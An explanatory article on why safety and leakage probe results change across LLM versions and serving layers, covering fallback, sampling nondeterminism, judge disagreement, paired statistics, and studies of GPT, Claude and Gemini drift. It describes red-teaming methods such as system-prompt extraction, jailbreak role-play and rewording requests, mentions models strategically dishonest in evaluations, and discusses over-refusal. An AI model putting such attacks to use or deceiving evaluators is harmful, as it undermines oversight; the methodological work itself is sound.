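# Re-testing safety and leakage probes after model updates: why results differ within one product family

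## Probes, model versions and the layers of a served system

Developers and outside researchers use probes to test large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A probe is a fixed input or scripted conversation, together with a rule for scoring the answer. Providers update their models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, so testers run the same probes again and often get different results. A newer version may give help that the older one refused, or one model may behave differently in a chat app than through the API, the interface that software developers use.

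OpenAI offers developers a current ChatGPT model under the name chat-latest. Suppose that in early May 2026 a tester prompts it to disclose the confidential instructions that an app's builder has placed before the conversation. The model refuses. In late October the tester sends the same prompt to chat-latest and gets back almost all of the instructions. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to its developer platform, records four updates to chat-latest between the two tests, on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. On 28 May OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT without renaming it.

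New weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) are the obvious explanation, but there are others. OpenAI may have changed a safety filter or a default setting. The app's builder may have reworded the instructions, or the tester may have switched to a different scoring program. These models also choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt in May might have succeeded too.

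### What counts as a failure

A safety probe tests whether a system gives harmful help or responds badly to a person at risk. When the request is for harmful help, the system fails if its answer contains usable help, even with warnings. It passes if it refuses, and it should also pass if it steers towards something safe without explicitly refusing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study of deployed systems, examined this behaviour in one of its probes. A scoring rule that only searches for refusal phrases would misjudge such answers. When a person is in distress, a bare refusal can itself be a bad response.

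A leakage probe tests whether a system reveals its hidden instructions, a secret in its context, or text from its training data. Each kind of leak needs its own scoring rule.

The hidden instructions are the system prompt, which a provider or app builder puts before the user's first message. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a paper on detecting leakage attacks, separates verbatim leakage, where the model repeats the exact text, from semantic leakage, where it paraphrases the content. A tester has to choose between these criteria before the first run, because a search for matching strings will pass a model that paraphrases its entire prompt. The tester also needs the true prompt for comparison, because models can invent plausible instructions. If the provider of a commercial product keeps the prompt private, the tester may be unable to tell an invented prompt from a leaked one.

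To test whether a model protects a secret in its context, the tester plants a password or code and tells the model to keep it secret. Literal disclosure is easy to score, but it is a narrow criterion. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which eight models held numeric secrets and received five increasingly aggressive requests to disclose them, 160 queries in all. The models refused every request, but the paper's decoders, which detect traces of the secret in a model's writing, still measured leakage. Models that pass a test for literal disclosure may therefore fail one that checks whether the secret can be inferred.

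Training-data leakage occurs when a model reproduces passages it learned from, such as pages of a book or somebody's personal details. The tester records a failure when the output matches a training document over some minimum length fixed in advance. The tester must also rule out that the passage came from the prompt or a web search. Because providers rarely publish their training data, this leak is harder to confirm than the other two.

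The failure rate is the share of runs that the judge (the person, program or model that scores the answers) marks as unsafe or as a leak, so three leaks in sixty runs give a rate of 5 percent. Used alone, this measure favours a system that declines every request. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often the system declines harmless requests, and they do this with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges in *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers whose requests trigger its safety filters, that legitimate work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger them. If a provider tightens such a filter between two tests, the failure rate may fall while over-refusal rises, and a tester who measures only the failure rate would report an improvement.

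### Versions, sizes and names

A model family can contain several models at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* shows four in late October 2026, from Claude Fable, the slowest and most expensive, through Opus and Sonnet to Haiku, the fastest and cheapest. Anthropic updates their version numbers separately. It has since replaced Fable 5.1 with 5.2 and left the other three at 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as Sol, Terra and Luna, from the most capable to the cheapest. In September it released the first GPT-6 model, Astra, as its new top model, and it added GPT-6 versions of Sol and Luna 19 days later. A tester who moves from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra therefore changes both the model's version and its place in the range.

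Reasoning variants work through intermediate steps before they answer, and may or may not be separate models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) matched chat products with the nearest API models. It matched Gemini 3 Flash Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to one API model with two thinking settings, but GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking to two different identifiers. OpenAI also uses "Fast" in another sense, for the Fast and Ultrafast modes it sells to speed up the processing of a named model.

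A snapshot is a model identifier that, according to the provider, refers to one fixed version, and it traditionally carries a date. An alias is an undated name that the provider may point to a newer snapshot. A missing date no longer reliably identifies an alias, however. Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, recommends snapshots for locking in a version but lists only the undated gpt-6-astra. Google says its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", but it swaps the model behind each "latest" name at every release.

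### The path of a request

A fixed snapshot of the weights is only one part of the served system that a tester queries. The system also includes product settings, such as the system prompt, sampling, reasoning effort, tools, memory, filters and routing, which the provider or app builder can change without retraining. The third part is the serving stack, which is the hardware, software and numerical precision with which the model runs. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name does not fix this configuration, and their measurements suggest that a dated name does not fix it either.

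How much of a served system an outsider can observe depends on the access surface, the route the tester uses to reach the model, such as an API, a chat website or a voice app. Wang and colleagues found that API and chat scores diverge on identical prompts. They divided the request's path into nine layers and recorded which ones they could hold constant, which they could vary, and which they could not observe. The account below follows a request through a somewhat simpler sequence of steps, some of which overlap in practice.

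The first step is routing, in which the provider's software decides which model and machines will handle the request. The decision may depend on the account, the subscription, the region or an experiment that the user does not know they are part of. A leakage probe that failed on a large model may succeed because the router has sent it to a small one. Testers can keep the account type and network constant, as Wang and colleagues did, but they cannot see or choose their experimental group. Some APIs name the model that answered.

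An input filter then checks the request, usually with a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. A new filter can turn a failure into a pass even if the main model has not changed. Anthropic's list of models with classifiers that can decline a request includes Sonnet 5.5 but not Sonnet 5, so a tester who compares those two may be comparing filters. The tester cannot switch the classifiers off. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API returns a refusal marker and usually a policy category. One category covers attempts to make the model print its internal reasoning, which is directly relevant to leakage probes.

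Testers can often choose what happens after a block. Anthropic lets developers send the declined request to another Claude model, which it calls fallback, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar automatic switch in Anthropic's chat product. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API may send later turns straight to the substitute model for about an hour. The API identifies the conversation by its opening text, so a scripted probe repeated within that hour may never reach the model under test.

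Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to decide what to do with answers that came from a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on these tests, reports that some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others tried to measure the whole system, including refusals and substitute answers. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, saw fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of its tasks. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, says that the software records which model served each answer and that fallback works only on Anthropic's own API. The same test script would get a refusal through Amazon's or Google's cloud where Anthropic's API returns another model's answer.

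The next layers are the system prompt and memory. A chat product puts the provider's hidden instructions before the user's message. A plain API request usually has none, so a probe for hidden instructions may find nothing because none are there. In a chat product, adding a sentence about confidentiality to the system prompt could stop a leak, and memory of an earlier conversation could restart it. API users write their own instructions and can keep them identical between tests. Users of a chat product can generally turn memory off, but they cannot read or edit the provider's prompt. Wang and colleagues had to use publicly circulating copies of such prompts, which they warn may be incomplete or out of date.

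The weights are the layer that testers usually want to compare in a re-test. Retraining can change the result of any probe in either direction. Testers choose weights by choosing an identifier and cannot inspect them. Public documentation does not fill this gap. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 providers and found none whose public documentation links a published safety evaluation all the way to the version that users reach.

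The serving stack can also alter answers while the weights stay fixed. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in the image encoding of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and advised developers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. The result of a probe that hides its request in a picture could easily change after such a repair. Outsiders learn of these changes if the provider announces them. Anthropic says that when a model with a stable identifier starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

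Sampling settings control how the software picks each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software draws one with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. When *T* is near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures, responses more often start with less likely words, including the first words of a leak. Reasoning effort determines how much intermediate work the model does, and more of it may help the model detect a trick or carry out a harmful task better.

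API users can normally set temperature and reasoning effort, though not always for every model in a family. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, so a tester who ran an older model at zero cannot repeat that condition. Defaults also change between versions, so a script that doesn't set reasoning effort would have tested GPT-5 at medium, GPT-5.1 at none, and GPT-5.5 at medium. Chat products offer at most a coarse choice between modes.

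Tools let the model search the web, run code or open files. They can produce a false leak, because a model with web search may find a published copy of its own system prompt and repeat it. In the API, tools are off unless the developer requests them, but products may call them automatically. Wang and colleagues could not disable web search in Gemini, so they began each request with an instruction not to use it.

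Last, an output filter can stop an answer while the model is still writing it, when half of a secret may already be on the screen. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output, but a tester may reasonably count it as a leak. With fallback on, a streaming request, which delivers text as the model produces it, keeps the interrupted passage, while a non-streaming request omits it. Two testers could therefore record opposite results from the same event. The API reports the interruption, but the tester cannot set the filter's threshold.

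### Ability and behaviour

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, which takes months for the largest models, it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text and acquires most of its knowledge and skill. Post-training, which includes what older writing calls fine-tuning, then adjusts the same weights with example answers, ratings and rewards to teach the model to hold a conversation, decline some requests and keep information confidential. Side effects are common. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, developers often cannot match a single parameter to a single trait, so a change made for one purpose can disturb something else.

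Because post-training is cheaper than pretraining, providers repeat it more often, and it can bring out or suppress an ability that the model keeps throughout. A dispute from 2023 shows how easily testers can mistake a change in behavior for a change in ability. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June snapshot did far worse. All 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually carried out the check, so the lower score reflected a change in the default answer rather than a loss of ability, which was poor in both versions.

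A probe set that contains only harmful requests has the same defect. A model that has only become more likely to refuse requests in general will appear to be better at recognising harm.

The division between pretraining, which gives a model its abilities, and post-training, which directs them, is less clear than it was in 2023. OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason with reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards successful attempts, so post-training can now add abilities too. The distinction still holds for most leakage probes. Any model that can follow a system prompt can also repeat it, so a version that refuses still has the ability. Training-data leaks are different because the model must first have memorised the passage, which happens mainly in pretraining. Even so, a model that leaks nothing in a test may still have the text memorised and have learned not to recite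 it.

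## How much a result varies when nothing was meant to change

A tester who runs the same probes twice on one version with identical settings will often get slightly different failure rates. A difference between two versions is meaningful only if it is larger than this variation, which comes from the software that picks the tokens, the wording the tester chose, and the judge.

### Random sampling and temperature zero

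*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect of random sampling on four small open-weight models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered 876 harmful requests twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, Gemma 3 12B, the most consistent model, got differing labels across its five answers for 12.6 percent of requests, and Llama 3.1 8B did for 23.6 percent.

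A model's answers vary most on requests near the edge of what it permits. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this measure, 89 percent of 112 copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The noise in a failure rate therefore depends on the mix of probes, so testers cannot rely on a noise estimate from a different set.

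Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, and more at high temperatures. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all five answers 90.3 percent of the time, and three answers matched it 94.8 percent of the time. For leakage probes, it is better to report the number of failures than the majority label, because a probe that fails one time in five would be labeled a pass, and a user who wants the hidden instructions can ask five times.

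This variation can persist even at temperature zero, a setting that ought to remove it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

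The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch that changes from run to run, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish their additions in an unpredictable order, but Horace He and colleagues showed that the operations a model uses to produce text give exactly the same result when the server repeats them on the same set of requests. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token.

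When He and colleagues rewrote these operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower, and a job on a smaller model that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, another program for running models. Its normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode always produced one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use such software, but API customers depend on the provider to use it and cannot see how many other requests share a batch with theirs.

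Answers to the same request often get the same label even when their wording differs. In Larsen's runs at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6 percent of requests, but the label changed for 9.2 percent. Across the four models, the label changed for between 4.9 and 12.0 percent of requests, and some of those changes came from the judge. Wang and colleagues measured this kind of test-retest agreement for both chat products and APIs.

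### Small changes of wording

Using identical wording in both rounds rules out wording as the cause of any difference between them. The result then applies only to that wording, and a slightly different request might have given a different result.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested how rewording a request affects refusals in two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The study began with about 65 requests per model that the model had refused, for material such as ransomware notes, keylogger code and malware. Heverin rewrote each request in 25 ways, for example by giving the model a role, adding a hypothetical or asking for less detail. The models still refused about 95 percent of the 3,274 rewritten requests. The exceptions were clustered, with all 87 of GPT-4.1's coming from 21 of its 66 original requests.

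The type of material mattered more than the style of rewriting. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with 24.0 percent of the rewritten requests for ransomware text and 9.3 percent of those for keylogger code, compared with 16.0 and 6.7 percent for GPT-4o. Neither model gave any help with malware code, so a probe set containing only those requests would have shown no variation in either model.

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. Each model answered each rewritten request only once, so some of the changes will be due to random sampling. Some rewrites also asked for a high-level description, which a model can often give safely, but Heverin's scoring counts meaningful description as partial compliance. The study presents GPT-4o as the stricter model, since 4.4 percent of its answers were not refusals, compared with 5.3 percent for GPT-4.1. Two equally strict models would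 differ by at least that much about 23 percent of the time by chance, even if all the answers were independent, which they are not.

One explanation for this sensitivity, given in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), is that earlier training taught models to refuse based on the intent a request seemed to reveal. In the paper's example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but flatly refused a blunter request for the same figures.

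Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found the same pattern with harmless requests. They assembled about 10,000 prompts in groups of close paraphrases, and models run at temperature zero accepted some phrasings of a request and refused others. They detected refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", and their similarity threshold for paraphrases was fairly loose, so some of these contradictions may come from scoring errors or real differences in meaning.

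### The judge

Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, score the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89.1 percent, but the Llama judge marked 5.6 percent of the answers as compliance and the Claude judge marked 8.3 percent. A tester who used Llama in May and Claude in October would have reported that failures had risen by about half, even if the model had given the same answers both times. In three quarters of the disagreements, one judge considered the answer partial.

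A judge can also label identical answers differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, and for 9 of those requests the Claude judge did not give all five the same label. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature. Setting it to zero should reduce this inconsistency, and so should scoring each distinct text only once.

People have trouble classifying partial answers too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled a model's answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a standard test of refusal. They disagreed on about 11 percent, typically where the model asked for clarification or stated a limitation before giving some help. WildGuard, the classifier they used as a judge, matched their labels on 96.3 percent of the answers they agreed on and 89.5 percent of all answers.

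Partial answers become more common when a developer stops training its models to simply refuse. OpenAI made this change with GPT-5 in August 2025 and calls the new method safe completions. Yuan and colleagues describe a grader that gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model learns to answer harmless questions in full, to give general, non-operational information where the details would be risky, and otherwise to decline with a short reason and some alternatives.

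OpenAI also trained two models that differed only in whether they learned to give safe completions or to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 percent. So the models were about equally safe but handled risky requests in visibly different ways.

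A judge that searches for refusal phrases can even get the direction of such a change wrong. Suppose an old version refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in the usual words and gives usable help with the other 10. The new version refuses 60, gives safe, general information in response to 35, and gives usable help with 5. Real failures fell from 10 to 5, but the judge's count rises from 10 to 40.

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel team's tests of a safety wrapper for commercial models. The team compared a detector that reads only the opening of an answer with a language model that judges the whole answer. The two agreed on 52.2 percent of 410 answers, and on only 30.6 percent in a later round. The detector missed refusals phrased as redirection.

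Other judges wrongly classify answers as refusals. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a standard refusal judge that wrongly flagged answers in which the model declined and then gave general information about the harmful topic. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human reviewers found a substantive answer in 27.2 percent of 500 supposed refusals. The errors were very uneven across models. Correcting them cut the paper's estimate of the knowledge that safety training suppresses from 20.5 to 1.9 percent for FANAR-1.9B, but left the estimates for most other models nearly unchanged. If a judge makes the same errors on both versions of a model, much of the error cancels out in a comparison, but the tester cannot count on this when the new version writes longer and more hedged answers.

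Judges that are commercial models can also change between rounds. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) fixed its judge to a dated Claude snapshot at temperature zero, but the judge's safety layer still kept it from scoring 34 of 800 answers, and a human had to label those. Khan and colleagues changed their judge's rules partway through, after finding that it counted a summary of a malicious instruction as obedience to it. They declared the earlier and later scores not comparable and applied the new rules to every condition in the next round. Similarly, a re-test should save all the answers from the first round and score them again with the judge used for the second. A person who does not know which version wrote which answer should then check a sample from each.

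The problem is harder with agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and files, because the judge has to assess a whole sequence of actions. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety bodies, ran a joint test of agents, published in July 2025 as *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, that covered leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which two models acted as agents in nine languages on tasks that included 79 about leakage. In one kind of task, the agent had to post messages from a file, and one of the messages contained a password. Some of the original test sets used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, which made the tools' outputs vary from run to run,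 so the organisers wrote fixed tools by hand.

Two other models and human annotators scored each run. The exercise measured the discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a judge model and the human disagree about pass or fail, excluding tasks the human could not assess. A tester can calculate this rate separately for the old and new versions to check whether the judge is equally reliable on both. The annotators could consult the judge models' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree. An agent that refused a harmless task failed it, so a more cautious version could fail more of these tasks without leaking anything. Singapore and South Korea followed up with 12 routine office and web tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) notes that automated and human scores may differ because people have different opinions about a task and its context.

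### Testing a difference

Suppose a tester runs 200 probes once on each version, with the same judge. The old version fails 12 (6 percent) and the new one fails 22 (11 percent). The standard error of a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent probes is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.7 percentage points for the old version and 2.2 for the new. The standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 2.2²), or about 2.8 points. The 5-point difference is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. If the versions had the same failure rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time. By the usual threshold of 5 percent, the tester has not shown a change.

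This calculation treats the results as if they came from two unrelated sets of probes. In fact both versions faced the same 200, and 9 of the probes defeated both:

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 9 | 3 |
| Old version passes | 13 | 175 |

Only the 16 probes whose results changed can show which version is worse. If only chance were at work, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would have a probability of about 0.02. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. It detects the difference because it sets aside differences in difficulty between probes. It also allows for random sampling, which adds changed probes in both directions.

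The test needs enough probes whose results changed. If only five changed, *p* is 0.06 even when all five changed in the same direction. Khan and colleagues found that one version of their wrapper raised the unsafe rate of GPT-5.3-Codex from 8.0 to 13.3 percent. That increase looks similar to the one in the example above, but 10 items got worse and 4 got better, so *p* was 0.18.

Running each probe several times reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs of the same probe. If *n* probes get *k* runs each, the standard error of the failure rate is √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*), where *B* is the variance between the probes' own failure rates and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same probe. With 200 probes, an overall failure rate of 10 percent, *B* = 0.06 and *W* = 0.03, the standard error is 2.1 points for one run of each probe and 1.8 for five.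 A tester who counted the five runs as 1,000 independent observations would incorrectly report 0.9. The tester can leave out *B* only if the result makes no claim beyond these 200 probes.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one failure rate per probe for each version and compare the 200 pairs. Rewordings of a single request also belong together, and Heverin's regressions grouped them by original request. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, takes a more flexible approach. It uses generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates how difficult each item is and divides the variation among its sources. Such a regression can also include the settings and their interaction with the version. Methods like these are not yet routine. NIST's *Towards Best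 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on separate draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

Testers often break their results down by type of harm, which raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent categories and no real change, the probability that at least one shows *p* below 0.05 is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each category would need *p* below 0.0025. The paired result of 0.02 above would then count only if the tester had chosen that comparison in advance as the main one. Khan and colleagues report that a later version of their wrapper significantly reduced unsafe answers on two of six models, with *p*-values of 0.035 and 0.036. Neither result meets the corrected threshold of 0.008 for six tests.

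### Rare leaks

A leakage probe often produces no failures, in which case the standard error formula gives zero, wrongly implying that the leak rate is known exactly. An upper limit on the true rate is more useful. If a model leaks with probability *p* on each run, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent. After 100 clean runs, the upper limit is therefore about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. For *n* clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 clean runs to lower it to 1 percent.

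Many reports state only whether a model leaked at least once, which makes the noise worse. A system with a true leak rate of 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of leaking at least once in 100 runs. If a tester runs two such systems 100 times each, there is about a 46 percent chance (2 × 0.63 × 0.37) that exactly one of them leaks. An update that changed nothing would then appear to have introduced or fixed a leak.

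Comparing the counts avoids this problem but detects only large changes. If the old version leaked in none of 100 runs and the new one leaks in 3 of 100, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives *p* = 0.25. The new version would have to leak in 6 runs for *p* to fall below 0.05.

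## The same safety probes run on successive versions and on larger and smaller models

Several research groups have each run the same safety probes on successive releases and found differences much larger than repeated runs of one version would produce. The groups disagree about whether safety improved or worsened, sometimes for the same model family.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early and widely discussed comparison of the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chen and colleagues sent each snapshot 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and labelled every answer by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. The fall for GPT-4 is too large to put down to chance, but the rise for GPT-3.5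 could be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.10).

They then wrapped each question in a popular jailbreak, a role-play story meant to get around refusals. GPT-4 answered 78 of the wrapped questions in March and 31 in June, while GPT-3.5 dropped only from 100 to 96. The June version of GPT-4 answered fewer questions than the March version both with and without the jailbreak, but it still answered more with the jailbreak than the March version had without it.

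The same update made GPT-4 far less willing to answer harmless questions. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, its response rate fell from 97.6 to 22.1 percent. OpenAI may well have wanted the model to avoid such questions, but if so, the drop from 21 to 5 could be part of a general reluctance to answer.

Chen and colleagues also used the poll questions to measure noise. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 differed on 27 percent of answers. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 percent of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version.

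The study became famous for its prime-number test, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised in AI as Normal Technology for containing only primes. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers in a revised paper. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, in which the March version of GPT-4 called almost all composites prime as well. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, which made divisors harder to find. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and a model can classify those correctly by looking at the last digit.

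The revised paper also suggests why the June version did worse. In March, an instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent. In June the model did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It scored 51 percent with or without the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor's central point still holds, because the test doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. But as they pointed out, a user whose prompts stop working may not notice the difference.

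The dispute shows why the harmless requests in a set of safety probes have to be about as hard to classify as the harmful ones. Almost any model will do well on a set that mixes requests for malware with requests for cake recipes, just as it would on a set of primes and even numbers.

The scoring rule also needs care. In a programming test, Chen and colleagues counted only code that ran exactly as the model had written it. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52 to 10 percent because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the rate instead rose from 52 to 70 percent.

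### Eight multimodal releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and their successors, using human raters instead of a judge model. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. Each model answered each prompt once, through its provider's API. Raters scored the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them, and marked bare refusals.

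An attack counted as successful if the answer contained any harmful content. For most of the models, the published success rates match the share of ratings above 1. The paper's main text gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than its appendix, but only the appendix is consistent with the ratings. The first two columns of figures below come from the appendix, and the other two are calculated from the rating counts. All figures are percentages.

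| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, image | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse | Bare refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 9 | 15.2 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 27 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 5 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 19 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63 | 61 | 53.4 | 2.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 60 | 50 | 43.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31 | 47 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
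| Qwen Omni | 33 | 35 | 26.9 | 40.0 |

Ford and colleagues conclude that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable, with overall attack success rising from 19 to 27 percent for GPT and from 9 to 19 percent for Claude, while Pixtral and Qwen improved a little. The most striking change, shown in the last column, is that GPT-4o met most of these prompts with a bare refusal and GPT-5 almost never did, which fits OpenAI's switch to safe completions. Claude's bare refusals also fell, from a lower starting rate.

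GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o on these prompts only if mildly harmful answers count as failures. Raters called 13.9 percent of GPT-5's answers mildly harmful, up from 4.0 percent for GPT-4o, and this accounts for the entire increase in harmful answers. The share rated moderately harmful or worse fell, with extremely harmful answers dropping from 5.2 to 1.4 percent. Claude's increase is more robust because it appears whether or not mildly harmful answers are counted.

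The change of raters is a further reason for caution about the GPT result. Seventeen people rated the first four models and twelve rated their successors. The analysis of refusals counts 29 raters, so apparently nobody rated both generations. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, and GPT's increase lies at that boundary. A slightly stricter second panel could have produced part of the increase.

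The measured change in safety also depends on whether the probes are text or images. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the attack success rate fell from 30 to 26 percent on text prompts but rose from 9 to 27 percent on image prompts. Qwen improved clearly on image prompts but not on text prompts.

### Three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Ford and colleagues compared models with different names, so a user would expect some change. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found large changes under a single model name. They told a model to persuade a simulated user of a claim, and a judge model decided whether its message attempted persuasion, regardless of whether it would work. The 600 claims range from harmless opinions to 100 extreme ones advocating things like torture or human trafficking.

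Google replaced the model behind its Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoint twice while Kowal and colleagues were developing the test, so they had results on the same set of claims for the previews of 25 March and 6 May 2025 and the full release of 17 June. The May preview attempted persuasion on extreme topics very often. On claims that advocate physical violence or the sexual abuse of minors, the June release attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the May preview. Kowal and colleagues had reported the May results to Google and take some credit for the improvement. Their claim is plausible, but the figures would look the same if Google had fixed the problem for other reasons.

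The improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on almost all of the extreme claims, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10 percent of the time, whereas in the 2025 tests GPT-4o had tried in most cases and Claude Opus 4 in about 30 percent.

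Newer GPT and Claude models look safer in this test and less safe in the one by Ford and colleagues. Both results can be right, because a developer can make a model stricter on some requests and more permissive on others in the same update. The extreme claims involve things that every developer forbids, whereas the multimodal prompts include a good deal of ordinary misconduct, and even a mildly harmful answer counts as a failure. The sharp fall in extremely harmful answers from GPT-4o to GPT-5 supports this explanation.

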